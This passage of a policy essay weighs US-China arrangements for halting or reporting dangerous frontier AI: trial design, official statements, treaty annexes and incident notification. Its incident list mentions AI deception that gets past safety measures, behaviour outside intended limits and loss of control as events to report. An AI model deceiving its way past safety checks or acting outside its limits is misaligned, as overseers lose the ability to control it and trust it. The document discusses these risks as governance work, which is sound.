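A better solution may be to put the burden of proof on developers, as the scientists in Beijing suggested. If a developer had to show that its model added less than five percentage points, a small, inconclusive trial would leave the model blocked, so the developer would want a large one. A trial with about 300 people per group would have an 80% chance of clearing a model that gave no help.

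### Are the official texts cheap talk?

A sceptic could object that a government can name a danger without committing to act on it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that favours an international halt to superintelligence, collects Chinese statements as signs of willingness to cooperate. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore, but neither he nor Zhang promised that China would stop anything.

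The sceptic is right that such statements are poor evidence of willingness to stop. The Chinese foreign ministry's dismissal of a proposed slowdown in September 2026 is stronger evidence, because the ministry was responding to a fairly specific suggestion. But negotiators can use official wording, such as TC260's near-copy of Biden's clause on weapons, even if its drafters didn't mean it.

Decisions that require a sacrifice, such as the American request to pause cryptography research, are better evidence. A comparable Chinese example would be a regulator making Alibaba or DeepSeek delay a model because of a catastrophic risk.

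### What if US policy reverses?

Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and his security memorandum on AI lasted about twenty. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should stop training models in return for a promise that the next president might withdraw. Relations could also worsen before then. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) pointed to new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington.

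American documents have changed between administrations, but both administrations named weapons and cyberattack as concerns. A halt trigger based on either would be more likely to survive an election than one based on loss of control. Congress could make such a trigger harder to reverse by putting it into law, though it has not yet passed a much less ambitious bill on frontier models.

Even a short agreement might be useful, because models improve so quickly that they could meet a trigger within two years, while the president who accepted it was still in office. But a halt that ended with the agreement would only delay the danger unless researchers used the time to make the models safer.

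### Can diplomats agree on exact wording?

Vague wording makes it easier for rivals to sign the same text, as the United States and China did at Bletchley. A halt trigger needs the detail that diplomats tend to leave out, because a government that wanted to keep training would exploit any ambiguity.

The two governments could put the political commitment in a short agreement and the measurements in a technical annex. The agreement might refer to models that substantially help non-experts make biological weapons, and the annex could define "substantially" and describe the test. Experts could then update the annex without reopening the agreement. The 1974 nuclear treaty also had a separate protocol on technical data, but it did not prevent the long dispute over measurement. An annex would help only if both sides already wanted the limit to work.

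### A duty to notify instead of a halt

A duty to notify the other government might be achievable where a halt is not. Neither side would have to give up a capability, which is the hardest of the five premises to satisfy. Errors would also matter less, because a one-in-40 chance of a false alarm is a serious problem if it triggers a halt but a minor one if it only triggers a phone call.

The two governments already have a channel for AI incidents, but no published definition of an incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that they need shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

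GCSP offers a possible list of incidents:

- theft of a model's weights
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm
- failure of biological safeguards
- deception that gets past safety measures
- behaviour outside a model's intended limits
- significant loss of control

It suggests a deadline of about 72 hours, similar to the one in New York's RAISE Act. Most of these events are easier to recognise than a doubling of novices' success. "Behaviour outside a model's intended limits" would need a narrower definition, or the two governments would have to contact each other every time a chatbot disobeyed an instruction.

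Governments could also notify each other when a model crossed a capability threshold, before any incident. The US might tell China that a model had passed an agreed line for biological uplift without revealing how. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Over time, the notifications could show whether the tests worked and whether both sides got similar results. The two governments would need to know this before using the same tests to trigger a halt.

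Notification has a serious weakness: a government that warns a rival about a dangerous capability also reveals that the capability is possible. Beijing might respond to an American report by putting more computing power into the same research. Each government would therefore have a reason to report accidents promptly but keep quiet about breakthroughs, even though reporting breakthroughs would give more time to act.
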